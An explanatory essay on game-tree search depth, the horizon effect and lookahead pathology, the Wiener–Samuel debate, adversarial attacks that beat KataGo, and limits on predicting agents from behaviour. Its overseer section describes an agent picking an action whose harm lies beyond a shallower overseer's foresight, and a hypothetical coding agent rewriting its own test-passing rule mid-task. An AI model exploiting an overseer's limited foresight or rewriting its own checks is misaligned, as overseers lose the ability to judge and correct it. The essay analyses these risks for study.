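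A shallower search sometimes ranks a game-deciding move well down its list. Posters in the forum thread *AlphaZero* discuss a bishop move by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. A 20-ply search by a conventional engine ranked the move seventh, about a quarter of a pawn behind its first choice, so a forecaster who listed only that search's top six moves would have missed it. One poster found that Stockfish 8 needed a depth of 51, and 45 hours on an ordinary processor, to rank it first.

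### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth can also make systematic errors. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) explains that such a program behaves as if the game ended at the last positions it reaches, which form its search horizon. If the program can delay a loss past the horizon, it treats the loss as avoided. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

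Suppose White has a king on f3 and pawns on g5 and h4, and Black has a king on h7 and a pawn on a2. It is White's turn. Black is about to move the pawn to a1 and turn it into a queen, and White can't prevent it. The program playing White searches two plies and counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9.

If White moves the king, Black promotes a pawn to a queen. White has two pawns against it, so the score is 2 − 9 = −7. White can instead give check by pushing the g-pawn to g6. Black must answer the check before promoting, and the reply that wins the most material within two plies is to take the pawn. Each side then has one pawn left, for a score of 0. Because 0 is higher than −7, the program gives up the pawn.

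If Black takes it, the program faces the same choice again. A king move leads to 1 − 9 = −8, while pushing the other pawn to h5 gives check and leads to −1 when Black captures it. White then has no more checks, so Black gets the queen and the score is −9. The program has given up both pawns only to delay the queen by two moves.

The two-ply search gave a score of 0 when White was hopelessly lost. A four-ply search would have found that Black can answer the first check by moving the king to g7, where White can't check it again, and get the queen one move later. But if White had a longer series of checks, a four-ply search could make the same mistake.

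Many programs therefore search deeper along lines in which one side gives check. Crafty's author says in a post on the Chessprogramming wiki that the purpose is to expose horizon effects, not to find deep checkmates as many people think. These extensions push the horizon back in the lines where delay is most likely. They can't remove it, because the search still has to stop somewhere.

### When searching deeper makes decisions worse

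A deeper search isn't always better than a shallower one, although the examples so far suggest it is. Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) that there are infinitely many game trees on which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology, or lookahead pathology.

This happens because a program picks the highest of many estimates, and the highest estimate is often too high. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) gives an example using Stockfish 17.1, a modern engine. Chess960 is a form of chess with 960 starting arrangements. At depth 10, the arrangement with the highest score gave White an advantage of 5.89 pawns, more than the usual value of a rook. By depth 15, the highest score for any arrangement was about 1.16, and none of the top three from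 depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20. The average over all arrangements was much more stable, so the shallow search was a decent guide to the typical arrangement but a very poor one to the extremes.

Minimax takes the highest or lowest value at every ply, so errors can grow as values pass back to the root. Suppose an evaluation function gets each position wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. If a player has two moves and both lose, the position will look like a win when the function gets either one wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With thirty losing moves, the probability is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Minimax can also correct errors, since a player with two winning moves will overlook the win only if the function gets both wrong. Whether deeper search helps depends on which effect is stronger.

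Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, shows both outcomes in two games that differ in only one respect. Judea Pearl invented the first game to study search methods. Each square of the board holds a 1 with probability about 0.38 and a 0 otherwise. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board.

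Nau calculated how often a program finds the right move when one option wins and the other loses. With 14 moves to go, a one-ply search is right 60% of the time, while a twelve-ply search is right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. A thirteen-ply search always chooses correctly. The twelve-ply search does worse than the one-ply search even though the evaluation function becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

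Nau's second game has the same moves, winning condition and evaluation function, but he fills the board differently. He randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every branch of the game tree, and a final square holds a 1 if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their path therefore tend to have similar prospects. With 14 moves to go, a one-ply search is now right 88% of the time and a twelve-ply search 98%.

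Nau suggests that chess mostly avoids pathology because it resembles the second game. A move changes the position only slightly, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. A player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most pairs of sensible moves. In the Fritz 6 results, the deeper version outscored the shallower one at every depth, which supports Nau's conclusion about chess but not his explanation for it. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, likewise says that pathology is infrequent in practice.

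It does occur in parts of real games, however. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. All contained situations in which looking further ahead led to worse decisions. The effect was strongest when each position had many possible moves, when nearby positions had little in common, and when the evaluation function could give only a few different scores, which produces many ties that the program has to break at random.

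These results are about minimax, but AlphaGo and many later systems use Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds its tree unevenly, through thousands of trial runs, and averages their results instead of taking the best and worst values. The most common version, UCT, chooses which move to explore next by the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average result of the runs through that move, n is the number of those runs, and N is the number of runs through the current position. A larger c makes the program spend more of its runs on moves it has rarely tried.

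Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that UCT can be pathological too. They generated artificial games in which a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ. For each setting they tested UCT on 500 games, with 10 to 100,000 runs per decision. When γ was 1, more runs led to worse decisions for every value of the exploration constant c and every number of moves per position that they tried. When γ was 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large c, and when γ was 0.5, it hardly happened at all.

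Averaging explains part of this. With γ = 1 and two moves per position, the position is won immediately after a good move and lost after a bad one. Further down the tree, the difference between the shares of winning positions under the two moves halves with each ply. After five more plies, 69% of positions are won under the good move and 66% under the bad one. If UCT explores widely, it averages over many of these deep positions and gives the two moves nearly equal values. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with a large enough c this happens even if the program evaluates every position perfectly.

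Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT becomes pathological in any real game. They estimated from 20-ply Stockfish searches that in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move change who is winning, which might put chess at risk. But in their artificial games they drew the evaluation of each position separately, so a program that misjudged one position could easily judge its neighbour correctly. A real evaluation function tends to give similar scores to similar positions even when it is wrong, which should make false wins rarer. They recommend that anyone who uses UCT first measure how its decisions change as the number of runs grows, instead of assuming that more search will help.

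## Whether lessons from game search apply to agents that learn

The programs in the search-depth experiments didn't learn during their matches. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, asked what happens when a program does learn. His main evidence was IBM's checkers-playing machines.

### Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

Wiener called it "an impossible task" for a checkers player to weigh the opponent's best reply, the best answer to that reply and so on to the end of the game. He also doubted that full lookahead would be the best policy even for a player who could manage it, because real opponents are limited too. Admiral Nelson won by acting on what he knew of his enemies' inexperience at sea. If he had assumed they would make the best possible reply, as minimax does, he would have fought long and indecisive battles.

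A good player therefore needs a record of past games as well as a search, and Wiener described a series of levels at which a machine could use one. At the lowest level, the machine plays by a fixed policy, giving set weights to things like captured pieces and mobility and choosing the move with the highest total. At the next level, it stops playing from time to time to go through its past games and look for weights that fit the wins better than the losses. At the level above that, it chooses which past games to learn from, since old games lose their value as the theory of the game develops. An agent that decides which of its own past tasks to store and learn from works at this level. Each higher level requires a longer record, and Wiener saw no definite limit to how high a level machines could reach.

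He reported that checkers programs that learn could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that such programs escape from "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Wiener also argued that although people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, the understanding may come after the machine has finished its task. If an agent makes 100 changes to its own code every day and a reviewer can understand 20 a day, the reviewer will reach the last change from day 30 on day 150. An off switch is little help in the meantime, because nobody knows whether to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand up because the body sends no information about its own position.

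Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", Samuel wrote. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

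Samuel's own experiments make this harder to accept. In his paper on the program, he reported that it could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without knowing how much weight each feature deserved or even whether it should count for or against a player. Using a procedure he had supplied, the program produced a set of weights that he couldn't have written down himself. No magic was involved, since the same procedure applied to the same games would give the same weights. But Wiener's argument requires only that the programmer can't foresee the result in time, not that the machine has magic or a will.

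Samuel's argument was stronger on goals. His program could make moves he didn't expect, but it had no way to acquire any goal other than winning at checkers. In its case, "escaping control" meant beating someone at checkers, and according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it never played as well as people claimed. Wiener's better examples are of machines that do exactly what people told them to do. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner went bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm came from the instructions the machine was given, so Samuel's principle offers no protection against it.

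Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a review, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. But Samuel conceded that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because Wiener believed computers would remain far inferior to brains, and that the gap had since narrowed a great deal.

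### An overseer who sees fewer steps ahead

Wiener's concern and the chess results suggest an analogy in which an overseer who can see a few steps ahead is like a shallow searcher, and a more capable agent is like a deep one. To make this exact, suppose the overseer looks d steps ahead to estimate how good each action would be for people, and allows any action that scores at least 0. The agent looks D steps ahead, where D is larger than d, and knows what the overseer will allow.

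| Action | Value to the overseer after d steps | Value to the overseer after D steps |
|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +2 |
| Q | +1 | −5 |
| R | −3 | −6 |

The overseer blocks R and allows P and Q. If the agent is playing against the overseer, it chooses Q. This resembles the horizon effect, except that the harm lies beyond the overseer's horizon instead of the agent's own.

The agent chooses Q only because its interests are opposed to the overseer's. In chess, the players' interests are always opposed, since one player's win is the other's loss. An agent that shared the overseer's aims would choose P, and its greater depth would help, because it would reject an action that the overseer would have wrongly allowed. An agent whose aims were merely different might choose either. A gap in foresight is therefore not enough to establish a danger, though it makes a conflict of aims more dangerous.

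The analogy also assumes an agreed measure of winning. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war from war games, and wins on points while the nation is destroyed. An overseer who searched as deeply as that machine would see the same final positions but score them differently. An agent that modifies itself may also change how it evaluates outcomes. Suppose a coding agent judges its work by how many tests pass, and at step 4 of ten it rewrites this rule to favour finishing quickly. A forecaster who applies the original rule to all ten steps will make wrong predictions from step 5, however carefully they search.

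In chess, the rules are fixed and both players know every legal move. If an agent has 30 options at each of six steps, a full search must examine 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. If the agent then writes itself one new tool, it has 31 options at every step and about 888 million sequences, and the original search covers none of the extra 159 million. Searching to seven steps would only add longer combinations of the old 30 options. The overseer can partly restore a fixed, known set of moves by controlling which tools the agent can run, but would still have to know how the world responds to each of them.

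Finally, the analogy treats search depth as the main source of strength, but Wiener's learning machine gets stronger by improving its weights, without searching any deeper. Modern Go programs gain far more strength this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time, played about as well without search as a top-100 European player. An overseer who is worse than the agent at judging positions can't make up for that just by looking further ahead.

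So the warning in the table applies to a learning agent whenever its aims conflict with the overseer's, but the chess figures don't apply. Searching one ply deeper changes the preferred move in about 16% of chess positions, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often an overseer would agree with an agent that has since acquired new tools or a new evaluation.

### Does looking further ahead keep paying?

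The analogy also depends on looking further ahead being very valuable. In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that in the real world this value shrinks the further ahead one looks. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but further ahead neither does much better than the seasonal average.

Today's temperature can quickly become less useful for forecasting. Suppose that on average four fifths of any unusual warmth or cold carries over to the next day. Knowing today's temperature then reduces the expected squared error by 64% for tomorrow, 11% for five days ahead and 1% for ten days ahead, compared with always forecasting the seasonal average. At ten days, even a much better forecaster with the same information could barely improve on the seasonal average.

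Barak and Edelman concluded that AI would have its greatest advantage in work that has a moderate horizon and that people can check, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country. They pointed to army test scores of Swedish men, in which engineers, lawyers and doctors did better than chief executives and politicians. They also thought that an AI with long-term plans should be compared with people who have capable AI assistants, which would need only short-term goals. By the same argument, an agent looking 50 steps ahead has little advantage over a human overseer looking 10 steps ahead if noise hides everything after step 12.

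Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that noise wipes out early differences only in systems that settle into a stable long-run pattern, whereas resources and technology can keep growing. Barak and Edelman's side replied that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so only simple trends remain predictable in the long run, and forecasting them takes no great skill.

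This answers the objection as far as forecasting goes, but an advantage can build up without any long-range forecasts. Imagine two companies that never look more than a year ahead. One gains an average of 2 points a year on the other, while luck typically moves the gap by 10 points a year in either direction. The better company has a 58% chance of being ahead after one year, 84% after 25 years and 98% after 100. Whether noise cancels an advantage depends on whether gains last, and gains in money, knowledge and copies of a program often do.

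Other critics accepted the point about planning but denied that it makes people safe. An agent with no special talent for long-range strategy could use short plans where it is strong, such as in breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman expected people to use AI to secure those networks. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on assistants doing what their users want, and one critic pointed out that they often don't. The chief executives' test scores are also weak evidence. If companies select executives for charisma or luck as well as intelligence, the average score will fall even if intelligence helps at every level. And scores from within the human range can't show much about abilities far beyond it.

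Even if Barak and Edelman are right about planning, their argument limits only what an agent can bring about on purpose, not by accident. Noise that prevents the agent from planning also prevents the overseer from predicting what will happen.

### Can one number describe ability?

Barak and Edelman also doubted that leadership talent is as easy to measure as chess talent, or that it transfers as well. Their example was Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT. A critic replied that leadership talent is harder to measure because it takes longer to judge and leaders don't start from equal positions, but that this doesn't show the talent is missing.

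The same disagreement exists about chess. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a character called Tessa admits that skill consists of many small differences across many kinds of position, but argues that most of these differences favour the same player, so a single Elo rating summarises them well. The blogger apriiori continues the scene in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, objecting that the best move against one opponent may be a poor one against another. Top players study their opponents' habits, and may choose an opening that an engine rates 0.3 pawns worse because the opponent won't be ready for it. They also steer the game towards positions that suit them, so averaging their skill over a fixed set of positions misses part of what makes them strong. apriiori still thinks that Elo works most of the time, and that an AI far better than all of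 humanity is possible in principle.

The Elo formula makes a prediction that can help to settle this. Dividing a player's expected score by the opponent's gives

E_A / (1 − E_A) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400).

Rating differences add up, so these odds multiply. If A scores 10 to 1 against B, and B scores 10 to 1 against C, then A should score 100 to 1 against C. This rule fails completely in rock, paper, scissors, where each choice beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Earlier research had suggested that in real games such as Go, such cycles become rarer as players get better.

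### Simple opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a Monte Carlo tree search then examines the suggestions. Visits per move measure how much it searches.

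Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run positions through KataGo's network and use the outputs to model its replies. It trained against weak early versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

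Wang and colleagues ran the attack again, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary used 600 visits per move. KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting they judged to be much stronger than any human. It still lost 36 games out of 50 with 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

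Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it. Its 97% win rate corresponds to odds of about 36 to 1, or a lead of about 620 Elo points over KataGo. If KataGo beats an amateur 99 times in 100, the Elo formula gives the adversary an expected score of 99.97% against that amateur, but the adversary actually loses. This strongly supports apriiori's point, in a game where one scale should work unusually well. It also reverses the usual lesson about depth, since a program with little general skill and a small search beat one that searched thousands of times more.

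People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness. They or Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against each repaired program, and all the adversaries in the table won by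 capturing rings.

| Program | Repair | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice against newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
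| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did help. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the researchers, adds that the adversary in the third row won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But no repair withstood every new attack, and the adversaries often needed only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat.

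In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the repairs generalise so badly. Rings can differ in their size, in the groups inside and around them, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. They are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and an adversary only needs to find one kind that it handles badly. Another attack made KataGo give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from winning back. The developer said that this blind spot was only two or three moves deep, in reply to a reader who suspected a horizon effect. The network's estimates didn't change when he changed the rule, probably because the rule almost never matters.

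A high average win rate can hide these weaknesses. Suppose that a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against one particular adversary. If it meets that adversary once in 10,000 games, its overall win rate is 99.89%. The average weights each opponent by how often it turns up, so a rare adversary barely changes it, even though the program's worst-case win rate is 3%. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited its weaknesses. The average was a good guide to its results against ordinary players, but stopped being a good guide once somebody looked for a way to beat it.

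Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be among the easier ones to make robust, because they are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. There is no decisive evidence for either view, but the second makes it hard to assume that greater skill will remove such weaknesses outside Go.

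KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, most observers had expected him to lose, since KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at that handicap. Yet Shin's estimated chance of winning at the start of the deciding game was 99%. That estimate evidently holds only for much better play than most professionals can manage, which was Wiener's point about judging a position without regard to who is playing. Shin won the last game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match did not test whether KataGo still mishandles rings.

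Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while others attack it. Wiener expected this to help, since tricks that beat a learning machine at one stage may fail later. But it is hard to tell when it has worked. In 2023, the original ring-capturing adversary won none of its 50 games against a repaired KataGo that used just 32 visits per move. Anyone who reran only the old attack would have concluded the problem was gone, but after more training the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

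## What past behaviour implies about behaviour in a new environment

KataGo's games against ordinary players didn't show how it would do against an opponent that captures rings. An observer might predict better by assuming that the agent knows what its actions lead to and chooses the best one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind work out how much this assumption helps. Their observer sees an agent's choices and the results in one environment, knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and must predict its choices in another environment without looking inside the agent.

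### World models and grounding

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a thermometer that reads 30°C is normally a sign of a hot room. If you warm the thermometer in your hand until it reads 30°C, you have intervened on the reading, and the room is no hotter.

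Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, called its world model, and took whichever action had the highest expected utility in that model. They call any probability that follows from the world model a belief. This describes only the agent's behaviour, and it could be accurate whatever goes on inside the agent.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every action there. This is plausible for an agent that has learned by trial and reward in that environment for long enough. An observer with plenty of data can predict a grounded agent in its training environment by calculating which action does best. This doesn't always work in a new environment, because two world models can agree about everything in training and disagree about what would happen elsewhere. The agent's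 behaviour in training fits both models, so the observer can't tell from it which one the agent has.

### Two world models that fit the same patients

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe. A patient's type determines their blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and whether they recover with each treatment. The AI tries to maximise recoveries, and it is grounded in its training environment.

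Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows what happened in training and what two possible world models predict for the new patients. In each pair, the first answer is for treatment A and the second for B.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training? | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
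|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share recovering | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models give exactly the results seen in training, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training. An AI with model 1 would give the new patients B, and an AI with model 2 would give them A.

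The training results may not support predicting B, because the second drug changes which patients have blood pressure at level 1. In training, those patients all belonged to types 1 and 4. Everyone given B recovered, compared with only half of those given A. The second drug brings the other three types to level 1 as well, and they may respond quite differently.

The observer can still put bounds on what the AI expects. The second drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who were already at level 1. Among them, A cures half (20% of all patients) and B cures all (40%). The AI might expect anywhere from none to all of the other 60% to recover, so it must expect A to cure between 20% and 80% of the new patients, and B between 40% and 100%.

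The preference gap is the difference between the expected utilities of two actions in the agent's world model. The lowest gap in favour of B is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The lowest gap in favour of A is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, when A cures 20% and B cures everyone. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the lowest gap in favour of the other were above zero. Neither is, so the AI might choose either treatment.

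In Model 2, the gap in favour of B is −0.4. The figure of −0.8 requires a third model, in which types 2, 3 and 5 all recover with B and none recover with A. Without data, both gaps could be as low as −1.

### When an observer can rule out an action

An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better in every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. The two are equivalent when the agent has only two possible actions. Weak predictability may still be enough when there are ten, provided the observer can rule out the dangerous one.

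The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition for an intervention that sets some variables to fixed values z, when the agent sees some information c before it acts. A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two actions d and d* for which L is greater than H, where

L = mq / (q + u)

H = (m′q′ + u′) / (q′ + u′).

Among the training cases in which the agent took action d, q is the share in which z held and the agent saw c, and m is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. q′ and m′ are the same quantities for d*.

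The remaining term, u, is the share of cases in which z didn't hold in training, and nobody has seen what the intervention does to these. Counting them all as failures gives L, the lowest expected utility for d that fits the data. Counting them all as successes gives H, the highest for d*. If L is greater than H, the agent won't choose d*. Bellot and colleagues also prove the converse by constructing a world model that fits the data and reaches both extremes at once, so no analysis of the same data could rule out more without further assumptions.

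A simpler case makes it easier to see why it matters how often z held in training. Suppose that the agent sees no information before acting and that its actions don't affect whether z holds. Write p for the share of training cases in which z held, and a and b for the average utility of d and d* in those cases. L is then pa and H is pb + 1 − p, so the observer can rule out d* when

p > 1 / (1 + a − b).

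For the medical AI, a is 1 for treatment B and b is 0.5 for treatment A, so p would have to be above two thirds, but it was only 0.4. If the difference between the treatments had been 10 percentage points instead of 50, more than 91% of the training patients would have had to have blood pressure at level 1.

Even when d always succeeds and d* always fails, p must be above one half. So data from one environment cannot rule out an action under a condition that held in half of the training cases or fewer, unless the actions themselves affect how often the condition holds. This limit is severe because the new conditions people worry about were mostly rare or absent in training.

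### More environments and vaguer changes

Data from several environments can help. Suppose the new patients will have blood pressure at level 1 and follow a special diet, and the treatments differ as before among patients who meet both conditions. If 30% of patients in ordinary training met both, the observer can't rule out A. But if the AI was also grounded in a clinic where everyone took the second drug and 80% followed the diet, the observer can rule out A, because 80% is above two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an environment of this kind never makes the predictions worse.

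The gap is much harder to predict when the AI has vaguer knowledge of the change. If it learns that blood pressure will work differently, but not how, it may expect the change to completely favour one treatment or the other. The gap can then be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the training data were.

An intermediate case is a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1 for unknown reasons. If the AI knows this figure, the observer can work out limits on the gap for patients at that level. These limits aren't always the tightest possible, so an agent may be more predictable than they imply.

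The paper also relaxes some of its other assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about training can be slightly wrong, more world models are possible. Bellot and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event) and used random sampling to estimate the lowest gaps as −0.55 and −0.88. The sampling missed the most extreme cases, and the exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9.

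The AI may also have learned a goal slightly different from the one the observer measures, such as its own idea of health. In the paper's example, at least 90% of the patients who recover also count as healthy by the AI's standard.

| What the observer assumes about the medical AI | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, blood pressure fixed at level 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
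| Grounded, 90% of patients at level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
| Beliefs wrong by up to 0.1, blood pressure fixed | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Slightly different goal, blood pressure fixed | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Grounded, nature of the change unknown | −1 | −1 |

An agent might also fail to notice small differences between actions. If it reliably prefers the better treatment only when the gap is above 0.2, then p must be above 80% instead of two thirds before the observer can rule out A.

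Knowing something about how the world works has the opposite effect. If the observer and the AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the training results at level 1 apply to everyone who takes the second drug, so B should cure all of them and A should cure half. The gap in favour of B is exactly 0.5, and the observer can predict the AI's choice. In this example, knowing that one fact about the causes of recovery helps the observer more than any amount of further training data would. The paper also derives narrower limits from a weaker assumption of this kind.

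### Whether the agent expects to be unfair or to cause harm

By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if they would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense. If 70% of a group's members do well, the agent may believe that their chances in the other group would have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, a difference of between −70 and +30 percentage points. This range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, which would mean the decisions are fair.

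Another definition is based on the effect of group membership when everything else stays fixed. The paper's limits on this effect are usually narrower than the range possible with no information, but the formulas imply that they too always include zero and are at least 100 points wide.

Behaviour reveals more about harm. By the paper's definition, B harms a patient who would have recovered with A but doesn't recover with B. In training, 40% recovered with A and 60% with B. From these two rates alone, the share of patients harmed by B could be anything from 0 to 40%, since the 40% who recover with A might be exactly those who don't recover with B. In the table, B harms only type 3, which is 20% of patients. The paper's formula for the range doesn't match its definition of harm, although it happens to give the same range here. The lower limit should be A's recovery rate minus B's, or zero if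 that is negative, and the upper limit the smaller of A's recovery rate and B's failure rate.

### Do real agents act on beliefs and a known goal?

All of this depends on the agent choosing as if it consulted a world model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a simpler version of this assumption on nine language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision that depended on it. They then checked whether one number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

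For the most capable models, the inferred belief put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions also carried over to areas and types of question that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit their method. For example, they asked for the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the decision was a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

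This is good evidence that capable models act fairly consistently on a belief about a single yes-or-no fact. It is weaker evidence that they have a consistent set of beliefs about what would happen under an intervention, which the medical example requires. The tests also covered only single decisions, not long tasks.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect agents to have world models. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt almost perfectly to a large family of interventions. If you know such an agent's utility, you can work out an approximate causal model of its environment by watching when it changes its choice.

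Suppose treatment A works only on patients without a certain gene and B works only on patients with it. You tell the agent what share of patients have the gene and raise that share gradually from zero. If the agent switches from A to B at 25%, it must expect the two treatments to do equally well at that point. Three times as many patients then lack the gene as have it, so the agent must think B is three times as effective on patients with the gene as A is on patients without it.

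A related theorem covers agents that can achieve long chains of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random, although the world model extracted from such agents is less accurate. These theorems support the assumption that adaptable agents act on something like a world model. They are less useful for forecasting, because the observer has to watch the agent under many interventions and may by then have already seen how it behaves in the environment of interest.

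They also require the observer to know the agent's utility. The agent that switched at 25% might instead think that both treatments are equally effective, but care three times as much about curing patients with the gene. *Math for AI safety* points out that many pairs of goals and world models fit the same behaviour, so nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. In the medical example, if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, the lowest gap is −1 for both treatments.

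The observer must also have seen the results of every action. If the AI always prescribed B in training, its record would contain nothing about A. The limits in the paper assume unlimited data, and with a finite record they would be wider still. The causal models also exclude feedback loops, so the limits may be unreliable when an agent's actions change its surroundings, which then change its later actions.

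### When the world model changes

The paper treats the agent's world model as fixed, apart from what people tell it about the new environment. But a learning agent keeps revising its model after the observer has made a prediction.

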